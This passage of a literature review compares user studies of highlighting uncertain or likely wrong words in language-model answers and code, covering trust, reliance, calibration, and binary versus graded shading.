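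The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of shades. The display with a cut-off appears to have used the same colour scale, so doubtful phrases could still differ in colour from one another. The main difference was whether supported text was coloured too, and participants may simply have liked seeing which parts were right. A better test would mark the same doubtful phrases in both displays, with one colour in the first and several shades in the second.

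Higher trust may not be a good result when half the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues argue that the displays helped calibrate trust, because participants who had first rated the answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing them, while the others trusted it more. Regression to the mean could explain part of this change, since people who give unusually high or low ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, whatever they see in between. A control group that rated the plain answer twice would show how much of the change it explains.

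Trust and ease can move in opposite directions. An earlier report on the first experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), also gives results for highlights in the source text that showed where the answer came from. These raised trust from 2.63 to 3.23 but lowered ease from 4.29 to 3.81.

### Choosing which words to mark

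An older experiment shows that the source of the scores matters even when every highlight looks the same. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with flawed code from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit.

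The team had six other programmers correct each piece of code to find the likely edits. A token's score was the fraction of them who changed it, much like an annotator share. One display marked tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The other marked low-probability tokens, and the team set its cut-off so that both displays marked about the same amount of text.

| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
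|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster when highlights marked the tokens most likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability tokens, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a real effect. Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no measurable benefit. Those highlights often fell on correct code, such as a new variable name, where the model had many other options.

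The programmers' preferences were weaker than these differences suggest. Thirteen ranked the version that highlighted likely edits first, nine preferred no highlights, and eight preferred the version that highlighted low-probability code. Their comments suggest that they mostly judged the quality of the code, which varied by task.

The result for likely edits is a best case, because the scores came from people correcting the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues also showed graded highlights only as mock-ups in interviews. Some programmers liked the idea of several shades, which they thought would help them decide what to check first, but almost all disliked exact numbers. Nobody worked with either design, so the interviews show only what programmers expected to find useful.

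### Whether highlights improve decisions

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that low-confidence highlights made people act as if they trusted the answers more. Designers generally expect such highlights to reduce trust, as *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) notes. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades where the model had given the word a lower probability. They could hover over a word to see its exact probability and set a cut-off to hide the lighter shades. Other groups saw a score for each reasoning step, one score for the whole answer, or no scores.

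| Measure | No scores | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all questions | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Final answers correct | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Shading raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level scores provide local reassurance. That would make sense if most words were pale and readers took pale words to be correct. Several of the programmers Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed assumed that code without highlights was correct.

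The experiment doesn't show whether shades are better or worse than a single mark, because no group saw single marks. The shades were also based on word probabilities, the type of score that had not helped programmers, so shading based on a good hallucination detector might work better. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, and others called it "visual noise".

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested binary highlights based on human fact-checks, so inaccurate scores can't explain the result. They gave 148 employees of their company AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a link to Wikipedia to check. Each participant saw only one treatment of the false content.

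| Treatment | Correct judgements | Opened the link | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False content highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True content highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False content removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False content made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Highlighting false content led to significantly fewer correct judgements than removing it or making it vague. Correct judgements fell from 78% without highlights to 66% with them. That drop was not significant, but the highlights clearly didn't bring the expected improvement, since a participant who rejected highlighted claims and accepted the rest should have been right almost every time. Fewer people opened the link when false content was highlighted, which might partly explain this, but the differences in link use were not significant either.

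Removing false content has an advantage in this test because participants never read the false claim they are later asked about. It would work less well with a real detector, which would also remove some true content, just as withholding whole answers based on their scores loses correct ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlights on uncertain words using tasks whose answers people could not simply look up. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Of the three interventions tested, highlighting had the least effect on how much people relied on the advice, and it worsened their impressions. Overall, the interventions reduced reliance on both bad and good advice. Only a disclaimer made people better at relying on the right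 advice, and only on the logic questions.

The most positive result comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), in which people chose between cars using a search tool based on a language model. With colour-coded confidence highlights, they spotted wrong information substantially more often and their choices became more accurate. The later experiments on medical questions and logic did not show a similar benefit.

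The type of error may explain the difference. In the team's first experiment, the tool gave a car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down. A reader can check a highlighted number like that with one more search. In a logic problem, the reader still has to work out the argument after finding the doubtful word. However, the studies also used different models, scores and displays, so this explanation remains untested.

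### When a shade is badly calibrated

Binary highlights can work well even with badly calibrated scores if the developer chooses a suitable cut-off. With graded highlights, the reader sees the whole scale and has to decide which shades are worth checking.

Suppose an answer contains 100 details. Ten each have a 60% chance of being wrong, thirty have a 10% chance and sixty have a 1% chance, so on average 9.6 are wrong. A reader checks every detail whose displayed chance of error is at least 20% and recognises every error among them. The table compares a calibrated display with one that multiplies the odds of error by 19 and one that divides them by 19. CORTEX's training would inflate the odds by this factor if one token in twenty were hallucinated.

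| Display | Shown for the three groups | Details checked | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 60%, 10%, 1% | 10 | 6 |
| Odds multiplied by 19 | 97%, 68%, 16% | 40 | 9 |
| Odds divided by 19 | 7%, 0.6%, 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| Single mark on the first group | Marked or unmarked | 10 | 6 |

All three graded displays rank the details in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. With the inflated scores, the reader makes 30 extra checks to find three more errors, and may eventually stop taking dark shades seriously. With scores that are too low, the reader checks nothing. The single mark works as well as the calibrated shades here because the cut-off happens to suit this reader. Shades would help more if readers differed in how much risk they accept, but only if the scores were reasonably well calibrated.

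None of these experiments varied calibration while keeping the text and the display the same. Do, Dugan and colleagues wrote their scores by hand and assumed a reliable scoring method. Villavicencio and colleagues left their word scores uncalibrated to reflect current practice but had no calibrated version for comparison.

The code experiment shows that displaying a score can change the outcome it predicts. At least 67% of the original programmers had changed each token marked as a likely edit. New programmers who saw no highlights changed or deleted only 46.5% of these tokens, so the original scores were too high for them. With the highlights, the figure rose to 64.7%. A developer who checked calibration against edits made after people had seen the highlights would therefore have overestimated the scores' accuracy.

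Even a calibrated number can mislead people who don't know what it measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence labels for whole answers. Some of the eight people interviewed took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. When asked to imagine mismatches, interviewees found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, but said high confidence in a wrong answer would seriously damage their trust. In an experiment with 5,151 participants, confidence and source indicators had small effects on perceptions, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

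*HoT* (2025) illustrates how strong highlights could mislead readers. In this method, a language model highlights the facts that support its answer, so readers may accept wrong answers because they look well supported. The paper suggests making highlights fainter when another model has less confidence in them. That model gave high confidence to 79.2% of the highlights in correct answers and 73.0% of those in wrong answers. If both kinds of answer had equally many highlights, almost half of the strongest ones would be in wrong answers. The faintest ones would be more informative, with about 70% in wrong answers. The paper did not test the shades on readers.
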